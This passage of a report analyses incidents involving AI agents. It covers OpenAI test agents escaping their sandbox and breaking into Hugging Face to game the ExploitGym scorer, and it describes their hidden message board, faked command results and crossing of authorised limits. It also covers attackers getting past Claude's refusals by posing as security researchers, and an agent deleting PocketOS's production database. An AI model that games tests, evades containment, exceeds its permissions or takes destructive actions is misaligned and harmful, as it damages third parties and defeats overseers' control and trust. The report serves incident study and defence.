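Dubach similarly points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that logs showing no bulk copying do not prove that no data left Hugging Face, and that the absence of a tampered package does not prove that the agents lacked permission to alter one. Hugging Face decoded most, but not all, of the agents' encrypted commands. The agents also placed some private data in public datasets, where anyone who came across it could have copied it.

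The outside investigation also has gaps. METR estimates that it saw a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. It found faked command results in about 7% of the transcripts, all apparently small tests, and could not rule out better-hidden fakes. OpenAI collected the message-board data on July 20, after agents had gained enough control over the system to delete or edit entries, though METR thinks this is unlikely to have changed much. METR also had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts because they were so long.

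OpenAI also set the dates that METR's review covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to July 13. METR gives the formal start as June 26, but nearly everything it reviewed came from July 7 or later. The events of May and the break-in at OpenAI on July 19 were outside the review's scope. For those events, the public depends on OpenAI's account, parts of which the security company CrowdStrike helped to check.

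### An attack or a failure of containment

The first reports, published before anyone knew that the agents were taking a test, described the intrusion as an attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented it as a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking. OpenAI kept much of that emphasis when it came forward on July 21, describing an "unprecedented cyber incident" and state-of-the-art capabilities.

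Others saw the intrusion as a laboratory accident. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* describes one company's evaluation causing a security incident at another. Dubach finds it weak to explain the intrusion by the model alone, because the tools, identities and software around the model also determine what it can do.

The events before July 8 support the containment explanation. Agents had been reaching the internet through the package service since May. After the outage, OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the exercises, but still let untrusted agents send requests to a machine with internet access. When it disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI still described the environment as "highly isolated". It has since removed the package service from that environment. If it had done so in May, the agents would have lost their main route to the internet, however capable they were.

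Weak containment only partly explains the intrusion. The repairs after the outage stopped the old methods, but the agents found new ones in less than two days. Weaker agents might have stayed inside the same flawed sandbox. After escaping, the actual agents also got through Hugging Face's defences, which were separate from OpenAI's sandbox. OpenAI wrote in its August report that the agents defeated "hardened production environments". Hugging Face described the weaknesses as familiar, which seems more accurate because a program for opening strangers' files could reach production credentials, although the two dataset flaws were new.

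OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) combines the two stories and calls the incident a "warning shot" about what agents can do when safeguards are missing. One of the outside investigators uses the same phrase in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and adds that the incident might be the last such warning.

On July 23, two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They named the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and that it requires companies to report serious events only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured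 testing". A developer could therefore argue that it did not have to report a break-in by agents taking a test.

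## Why the OpenAI agents attacked

The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for something on its servers that would help them cheat on a hacking test in which many of the tasks had no solution. Nobody at OpenAI told them to attack. The agents could search together because they had found a way to send each other messages. OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on this, but they differ on what the agents were looking for.

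### The test they were taking

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then run code it has no permission to run, and prove it by reading a flag it could not otherwise access.

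In the published version of the test, an agent passes a task only if it captures the flag by using the intended flaw rather than a shortcut. A second agent judges this by reading the record of the attempt. In the developers' runs, which had a two-hour limit, Claude Mythos Preview passed 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 120.

The second check is meant to catch reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's example is a game-playing agent from about ten years ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. Today's models more often look up the answer on a public website. Breaking into another company to improve a test score was also reward hacking, but unlike those examples, it harmed others.

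### Tasks that no model had solved

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Part of this gap arises because an agent that solves its task submits the flag and stops, while a stuck agent may keep running for days and has more time to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents that could do more reasoning were more likely to take part, and it had allowed some of them far more than its customers can use. Agents with hopeless tasks probably used more of their budgets, so these figures can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of running time.

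A task that no model has solved isn't necessarily impossible. METR cites an estimate by the test's developers that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that no model solved. The difference may exist because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent got its flag, so models could have passed some impossible tasks by another route.

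### A check that did not exist

The main message board began late on July 8, when an agent posted a request for help. It had concluded that its task was hopeless because the target program discarded the output of the flawed code. Within an hour, another agent suggested that they could work out their flags from published information about the test. A third later confirmed this by comparing the result with a real flag.

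The agents could then have submitted their flags and finished. But some of them had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second agent to examine how they had got the flags. OpenAI had left that check out of its own version of ExploitGym, so the flags would have passed anyway, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

The agents couldn't easily discover this mistake, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so an agent that passed couldn't tell the others. Some agents that had already seen their flag described themselves as "poisoned". They believed the scorer would find the first place the flag appeared in their records and disqualify them, even if they later captured it properly.

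OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a test is marked. The agents reasoned carefully from the published rules, but OpenAI was using different ones.

### How the agents divided the work

The board's roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. By METR's categories, about 59% of the ordinary messages shared information or ideas, 30% asked questions or made requests, and 11% reported results.

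A few agents handed out much of the work. The most important early coordinator had the same task as the agent that started the board, but a much larger budget. That agent sent the coordinator a file of notes, and the coordinator then issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of the work they received. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that started with this coordinator.

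Most of its projects aimed to make a cheat look legitimate by replacing the target program with an easier one, interfering with the scorer or falsifying the agents' own records.

Some experiments were likely to ruin the chances of the agent that ran them, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and urge them to volunteer. One agent promised to disable its own target program, then tried to delay. Another agent told it that it was already "poisoned" and so had no score to lose, and that the result could save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent appears to have agreed.

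The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could claim a job, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. In one case, an agent announced a countdown before replacing another agent's missing file, and went ahead when it heard no objection. In another, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier step and took their silence as consent. By July 13 some agents were signing their messages cryptographically, after one had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action.

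The Hugging Face attack started as a minor part of this effort. On July 9 the board's founder noticed a restricted dataset on the site, thought it might be useful, and asked whether anyone had credentials. Another agent found some the next day. On July 11 agents showed that they could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds then dropped other projects to join in, and new coordinators assigned them to separate parts of the intrusion. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

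### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

Hugging Face believes the agents expected it to host the test's solutions and that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat, according to the extract that Schneier reproduces. OpenAI gave a similar explanation on July 21, and its August technical report still described agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. It looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment and recorded every motive they gave in their written reasoning.

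| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer for about 60% of these agents, and solutions or records of attempts for about 30%. The two motives are hard to separate because a record of someone else's attempt might contain a solution and might also show how the scorer had judged that attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels and METR had no time to check them closely, so these percentages are rough.

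The fact that the agents already had their flags is better evidence for METR's reading. An agent that knows its flag and believes its task is impossible has little use for an answer key, but a strong reason to find out what the scorer will accept. Hugging Face could not easily have told these purposes apart from its logs, because an agent would have copied the same datasets for either. OpenAI also moved towards METR's view in the summary of its August findings, writing that thoughts about the grader often kept agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag.

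If the agents had only wanted answers, better protection for the solutions might have removed their motive to attack. On METR's reading, an accurate description of the scoring might have done more to prevent the attack, though it would also have let the agents cheat without attacking anyone.

METR's evidence has its own weaknesses. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research colleague spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, often adopted the agents' point of view. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had deliberately given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. OpenAI restricted the period under review and could redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the investigators noted. METR took no payment, but it used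 roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for the analysis.

### What the agents knew

The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that METR checked for this, agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another recognised that the attack was outside its scope but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

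The agents could describe the limit they were crossing, which counts against the idea that they simply misunderstood what OpenAI wanted. They may still have misjudged how much the limit mattered.

Some agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that saw others running code on Hugging Face's servers and called it "clearly unethical". Others refused only certain actions. One agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way, but it kept investigating with stolen credentials. Another wanted to email a dataset's owner from the machine the agents had taken over at Modal, and asked the board for permission. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agent that vetoed it was apparently the same one that had found the leaked Hugging Face tokens and built the first malicious dataset.

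Approval from other agents could also overcome an agent's doubts. One agent paused because its task did not cover real infrastructure. Another agent, which had no more right to approve the attack than the first, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead.

None of the agents alerted a person. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting the problem wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few instead raised their concerns on the message board, where most readers were other agents that were also trying to cheat.

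### How training may have contributed

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, including cheating.

OpenAI found examples of this in the training of the experimental model that led the attack. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time directly. In another, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the testing system to reach the original and copied it into its answer. Both agents received a reward. This sort of probing became more common over at least one training run that contributed to the model.

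OpenAI had also trained the model to be highly persistent, and it rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. OpenAI is now expanding its rewards for agents that recognise a broken task and stop or ask for help, which suggests its earlier training gave them too little reason to do so.

The communication probably grew out of legitimate teamwork. OpenAI teaches its models to divide a job among several agents through an official messaging tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool improvised one. An agent would leave itself a note in a shared service, and another would find the note and realise that another agent was there. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during one training run, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were supposed to keep separate, rose sharply. OpenAI trained the experimental model while agents had an earlier message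 board on the package service, so the model may have learned during training that the service could carry messages.

These trends fit OpenAI's explanation but don't prove it. The company looked for them after the incident, using monitoring it had improved with what it had learned from the incident. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without the rewarded cheating or the improvised messages and see whether it still joined an attack. METR could not check this part of the account because OpenAI had excluded the origins of the behaviour from the review and locked away the experimental model.

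The experimental model's training cannot fully explain the attack, because about 5% of the agents involved ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product. The Sol agents did, however, join a board that the experimental model's agents had started. Their small share doesn't show that Sol agents were less likely to join, since it also depends on how many of them OpenAI was running.

### An outlier or a common combination

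OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. But its own findings suggest that each factor is fairly common. OpenAI says it is difficult to ensure that every training task can be solved as intended, and it wants models to be persistent and to work together. It also says all current frontier language models engage in reward hacking.

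The combination had occurred before. Two agents left the stray file and note that led to the first message board in May. One was filling in a spreadsheet and the other needed protein data. Neither task was a hacking exercise, and neither agent could reach the files it needed. METR says agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, NYU professor Justin Cappos argues that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless their developers train them otherwise. His claim fits the agents that kept going, but it is too broad because others stopped or refused to send an email.

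The numbers give some support to both views. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and even if the total was only 20,000, the 1,200 on the board were just 6% of them. Finding the other agents was therefore unusual, but joining the attack was normal among agents already on the board when it began.

A large experiment can also make a rare action likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. If 20,000 agents ran independently, at least one would start a board about 86% of the time, and the others could then find it. One agent's action may be an outlier, but calling it that understates the risk for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents.

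### OpenAI's propensity test

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model taking ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions from its commercial products. The agents had run with much lighter instructions in July. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it attributes the result to ChatGPT's software in one place and to the software of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

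Such a large effect is plausible. In the Stanford penetration test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused the work in one harness and never refused in another. The effect is also encouraging, because a company can change a model's instructions much more quickly than it can retrain it. But it means that much of the protection lies outside the model, so someone who runs the same model with other software and instructions may not be protected. OpenAI's result does not show how much of the effect came from the software and how much from the instructions.

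OpenAI published the size of the reduction but not the rates before and after. If the tendency fell from 50% of runs to 0.5%, a group of 20,000 agents would still include about 100 that tried to break into something. If it fell from 1% to 0.01%, there would be about two. This number matters because one agent's discovery can draw in hundreds of others.

How the agents behave in a group is also uncertain. In July, some agents went ahead despite their doubts because others were already attacking or had told them to proceed. Testing agents alone would not reproduce that pressure, and a short test would not show what they might do after several days without progress.

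A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. A September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a later model, cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, partly because models can be aware that they are being evaluated. The same caution applies to the propensity test, which OpenAI designed around an attack it had already studied in detail.

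## Attacks in which people directed the agents

Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, but in other attacks spies and criminals have picked the victims and used agents to do much of the work. Investigators have described six of these directed attacks in some detail since November 2025. Headline writers often call the agents autonomous, which could mean merely that an agent typed the commands, or that no person made any decision between the start of the attack and the harm.

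### Thirty organisations and a false security company

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group that the company believes works for the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

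The operators told Claude they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude then scanned networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and collected passwords and keys. It tried those credentials on internal databases and other services to see what each gave access to, and sorted the stolen data by its likely value.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People picked the targets, approved the move from scanning to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to keep. Because the operators could have stopped the campaign at any of those points, Claude's share of the work is a poor measure of how much control it had.

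Claude also invented some of its results, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries. ARTEMIS made a similar error at Stanford, where it reported a successful login after the server had rejected it. Anthropic considers the need to check Claude's findings an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group used Anthropic's own service, so the company could read the prompts and had a better view than most investigators of who did what. But it published no file signatures, network addresses or other traces that other companies could look for in their logs, so outsiders have to take the attribution and the 80 to 90% figure on trust.

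### Nine Mexican government bodies

In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reported that someone had used Claude to steal data from the Mexican government. *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the intruder prompted the model in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, find flaws in government networks, write scripts to exploit them and automate the theft. According to a press report quoted in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (Schneier, 2026), Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks.

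Claude also objected when the intruder asked it to delete logs and command histories. SC Media reports that the intruder got around Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as authorised security research. The espionage case Anthropic reported involved nearly the same pretext, which is hard for a model to reject because real penetration testers make the same requests. Claude had no way to check whether the Mexican government had agreed to a test.

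Gambit's victim count changed between its two reports. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) gave the February count as ten agencies and a financial institution. According to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, Gambit's longer technical report of April 10 counted nine government organisations and dated the campaign from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. The intruder used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for everything from reconnaissance to analysing the stolen data.

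The stolen material included 195 million taxpayer records, along with civil registry files, voter lists and government employees' credentials. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the taxpayer total must include businesses, duplicates or people who have died, and is not a count of victims. The tax authority and the electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This supports the claim that the intruder used Claude but does not confirm how much data was stolen.

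The word "autonomous" fits this case poorly. Paganini reports that the intruder sent Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts, an average of at least 20 a day over seven weeks. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) describes a combination of manual techniques and AI-assisted automation. With the models' help, one person did an amount of work that might otherwise have needed a team.

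Claude showed more initiative in the part of the campaign against a municipal water utility, which Dragos, an industrial security company, investigated separately. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* reports that Dragos found Claude had "independently identified" the importance of the network that controls the utility's equipment. Claude then looked for ways to cross into that network from the office systems. The intruder had chosen the utility, but Claude seems to have suggested the most dangerous target inside it.

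Banning the accounts may not have ended the activity. Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has tracked a related cluster of attacks in which the attackers were still setting up infrastructure in June 2026. Reports on that cluster describe attackers using several models, including Claude and GPT-4.1, to troubleshoot.

### From a notebook server to a database

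On May 10, 2026, Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed an intruder move from a notebook server to an internal database in under an hour. A notebook server lets analysts run code through a web page. This one was reachable from the internet and had a recently disclosed flaw that let anyone run code on it without logging in.

Every later step depended on a credential. The intruder found two cloud keys on the notebook server and used them to fetch a private login key from the cloud account's secret store. That key opened a bastion, a guarded machine that staff connect through to reach an internal network. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in eight short sessions on the bastion, the intruder found a database and copied its structure and full contents. The notebook server's keys gave access to a secret that opened a different part of the network, so least privilege, which limits each credential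 to the access it needs, might have stopped the intruder from fetching the login key.

The intruder also hid where the requests came from. Twelve requests to the cloud provider arrived from 11 different addresses within 22 seconds, so a defence that looks for repeated requests from one address would have found almost none.

Sysdig reported that the copying took under two minutes, and several headlines repeated the figure. That time probably reflects the size of the database more than the agent's skill, since a script copies data just as fast. The time for the whole attack chain is better evidence of skill, because an intruder who had never seen this network had to work out what each key was for.

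Sysdig attributes only the steps after the break-in to an agent. Alger (2026) reported in Security Magazine that AI had driven the entire attack, although Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, told Alger that "the attacker" had exploited the notebook. Sysdig inferred the agent's involvement from the intruder's behaviour, so Digital Today is more accurate in saying that the company believes an agent was involved. Sysdig describes this as the first agent-driven intrusion its team has "captured", a word researchers often use for attacks on decoys. If the database was a decoy, the intrusion still shows what the agent could do, but nobody lost any data.

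### Extortion in under ten hours

A criminal used agents to get through a company's network in less than ten hours and then demanded a ransom. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes the intrusion, which began at a public API endpoint, an address where outside software can send requests. One agent mapped the company's internal services, while others searched its code for tokens and passwords that developers had left in it. The tokens gave access to the system that stored the company's secrets, including its master administrator credentials.

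The attacker then misused the company's automated build system to obtain cloud keys, and used them to run the company's own AI services for the next stages of the attack. The company therefore paid for the attacker's computing, and the traffic was harder to notice because the company used the same services every day.

One control that worked was branch protection, a rule that blocks unreviewed changes to code. It stopped the attacker from planting back doors in the files that define the company's cloud set-up. Elsewhere the agents set up several ways back in, using login keys, cloud identities and the build system. Revoking one stolen key would have left the other routes open, so Unit 42 advises companies to cut off every kind of access at once.

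Unit 42's diagram of the attack shows the attacker setting the objectives and making the "consequential decisions", while agents carried them out and adjusted as they went. Unit 42 also writes that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously", which would be consistent with this if the word covers only the steps between those decisions. The attacker also had the agents write an 80-page audit of the company's security, listing dozens of weaknesses they had exploited.

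Unit 42 estimates that the same work would normally take people around two weeks, though nobody timed a human team on the same network. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) points out that the methods were not especially new. The reliance on credentials wasn't new either. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that weaknesses in identities and logins played a material role in almost 90% of Unit 42's investigations.

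Unit 42 does not name the company or report whether it paid, so the harm is unclear.

### Google's six-hour case

The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report from the company's threat intelligence group, describes a quicker operation. In the spring, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there to steal credentials from other organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes the main parts of the setup as an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions. Investigators suspect the motive was money.

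The agents followed written playbooks that the attacker had prepared, and they handled errors and changed network addresses without continuous human input. They scanned for weak systems and took thousands of credentials in under six hours. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that this time includes planning and building the system as well as running it. Marlow Cycles, which took 30 hours in the earlier example to notice an intruder and revoke its keys, would have been too late in this case and in the Sysdig and Unit 42 cases.

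The organisation whose cloud systems the attacker took over lost control of its machines, and its addresses then appeared in other companies' logs as the source of an attack. A defender who trusts traffic from well-known businesses would have struggled to tell the attacker's requests from ordinary ones.

Google separately found an exposed server running Recon, a platform that used agents for reconnaissance. The platform later became a dashboard that could organise and test more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. Stolen credentials are worth much less if nobody knows which ones work, and testing them is tedious. Agents can do it cheaply, so a company with a single leaked key has less reason to hope that nobody will try it.

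The agents in the six-hour case had considerable freedom over how to carry out the work, but the attacker had chosen the work and written the instructions. As of September, according to CyberInsider, Google's researchers had not seen attackers run a fully autonomous system that both discovered zero-days and exploited them against real targets. A Chinese-linked espionage group had tried to build an agent that could study a target and choose its own actions, but had not succeeded.

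### The first attack without a person

Ten weeks later, Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google named exploit_agent. The system compares the code of widely used software before and after a fix, identifies the flaw, writes an exploit and uses it on systems whose owners haven't installed the fix. Other scripts explored the victim's network, guessed passwords and installed web shells, which are hidden pages that let an intruder control a server, and one script deleted rival attackers' web shells.

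Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name a group or a state. It described the attackers as Russian-speaking based on comments in the code.

This goes further than anything Google described in September, but it doesn't quite fill the gap Google identified then, because a flaw that the maker has just repaired is no longer a zero-day. Finding it is easier than finding an unknown flaw because the fix shows where to look. A company is protected from this method if it installs the fix before the attacker can exploit the flaw. For companies like Marlow, which have to wait for their suppliers, the most dangerous period may now begin when a fix is published.

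People still built exploit_agent, supplied the keys for the language models it used and presumably chose which websites to attack, or at least how to choose them. A comment in a configuration file showed the user where to enter those keys. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reported that the company now places the threat at stage 5 of its scale for AI attacks, in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. That is hard to reconcile with a headline about full automation, unless the operator only starts the system.

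Google's claim to a first also needs a qualification. It makes sense only for directed attacks, in which somebody wanted the break-in to happen, because OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July with no person guiding them.

Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announced the findings and promoted the company's own AI security product. But John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, said in Google's statement that the methods were not groundbreaking and that the attacks exploited unfixed problems faster and at a larger scale.

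### The rise since September

In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. By the autumn, they could download much of what they needed, because several agent frameworks written for penetration testing were open source. Google saw attackers use two of them, CAIRN and PentAGI, against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. At the end of October, Google published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to repairing the damage from intrusions that used such frameworks, including ARTEX, which the decoy experiments also tested.

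Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It named ARTEX as the framework attracting the most attention. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that ARTEX was reportedly involved in a compromise at the European Commission. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) says that some of the attacks caused downtime, while others gave the attacker a foothold that agents or people could use later.

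The agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to free frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This makes account bans, one of the defences in the earlier cases, less effective. Anthropic could ban the accounts used to attack the Mexican government, but no company can ban someone who runs an open model on their own machine, and exploit_agent used locally hosted models as well as commercial ones.

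None of the weaknesses in the attacks the NCSC had seen were new, and the agency thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The six cases mostly support this, since they relied on passwords left in code, a notebook server open to the internet, and keys that gave more access than they needed to. But organisations have known about these practices for years, and many still don't follow them. An agent can also check thousands of organisations for the one practice each has neglected.

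The NCSC's position had been slightly different three weeks before that warning, when its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, also reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws that software makers were finding. Both statements can be true, because the attacks that increased from September used old weaknesses, while most of the newly discovered flaws may not have reached attackers yet.

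Google's figures suggest that some attackers had used AI to find zero-days. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, up from a monthly average of about 11 earlier in 2026 and eight in 2025. The count doesn't show how many of these flaws attackers found with AI, and better detection would also raise it. Other figures overstate the danger. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most didn't work.

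The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November, predicted AI-powered attacks on critical national infrastructure in Britain within two years. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. Targeting a sector can mean scanning a power company's website, so the warning doesn't establish that anyone has disrupted a power supply or a hospital. The Mexican water utility is still the clearest public example of an intruder using an agent to try to reach industrial equipment, and there is no report that the intruder reached it.

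In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC expected AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks more than attackers' aims, which it judged unlikely to change. In a further warning in December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, it told all organisations to reconsider their risks because the leading models keep improving.

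### How investigators know that an agent did it

A victim's logs show commands and times but not what produced them. The six cases rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

| Case | What people did | Evidence for the agent's part |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's espionage case | Chose targets and approved each major step | The model provider's own records |
| Mexican agencies | Sent over 1,000 prompts and did some work by hand | Recovered forensic material, and Anthropic's investigation of the accounts |
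| Sysdig's database theft | Possibly carried out the break-in | The intruder's behaviour after the break-in |
| Unit 42's extortion case | Set objectives and made the main decisions | Files and scripts the attacker left, and the attacker's own statement |
| Google's six-hour case | Wrote the agents' instructions | The instructions and playbooks |
| exploit_agent | Built and configured the system | Code and victim data on the attackers' server |

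The first two cases have the best evidence, because a provider can connect prompts to commands. Unit 42 relied partly on what the attacker told it during ransom negotiations, and extortionists benefit from seeming formidable. Unit 42 also found parallel requests to several models, structured text notes that agents had passed to one another, and scripts that a model had probably written.

A script that looks machine-written shows that someone used a model to write code, perhaps weeks earlier, but not that a model was making decisions during the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents run 50 of every 1,000 intrusions, and that a certain trace appears in 80% of those and in 10% of the other 950, because many criminals now write their scripts with a chatbot. Investigators would find the trace in 135 intrusions, of which agents ran 40, or about 30%. If agents ran 300 of the 1,000,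 they would account for about 77% of the intrusions with the trace. The same trace should therefore have been weaker evidence of an agent in May than it is now, provided that ordinary criminals haven't also started leaving it more often.

Investigators also miss attacks. Google's analysts found that the tools in its November report traded stealth for speed and left noisy traces, which makes such attacks easier to discover and to attribute to an agent. A careful intruder who used an agent only to sort through stolen files might leave nothing that a victim could recognise. Anthropic and OpenAI can look for misuse of their own services, but they can't see what happens on someone else's open model. Agents are therefore probably involved in more attacks than the known cases suggest, and are probably less noisy.

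Publicity can also inflate the number of attacks attributed to AI. After a summer of news about agents, a company that has suffered a break-in may be quicker to suspect AI, and blaming AI is less embarrassing than admitting that a password was left in a public file. Some of the NCSC's "marked rise" could come from changes in what organisations report, though the spread of free attack frameworks is a good reason to believe that most of it is real.

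Nearly all the detailed accounts come from companies with something to sell. Unit 42's report ends by recommending its own AI defence service, Sysdig sells cloud monitoring, and Gambit was a little-known start-up before the Mexican case. Each also gains attention from being first, and three of the six accounts claim a first of some kind. These incentives mostly affect which cases the companies publish and how they describe them. The time stamps and lists of stolen credentials deserve more trust than the descriptions of the attacks, because customers would eventually notice if the technical details were false. The NCSC and the FBI have no product to sell, and the NCSC has stressed more than the companies have that the weaknesses are old.

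## Agents that damaged the systems they were working on

When an agent damages a system during assigned work, the owner knows whose agent did it, because the owner started the agent and gave it access, whereas investigators of an attack often have to find this out. The harder questions are why the agent took the destructive step and whether a better model or narrower permissions would have prevented it.

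### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how an agent deleted the company's production database on a Friday afternoon. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, a code editor. During a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The volume held the production database, and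 a single request deleted it in nine seconds, with no confirmation step.

The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with the database, and the newest copy it could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

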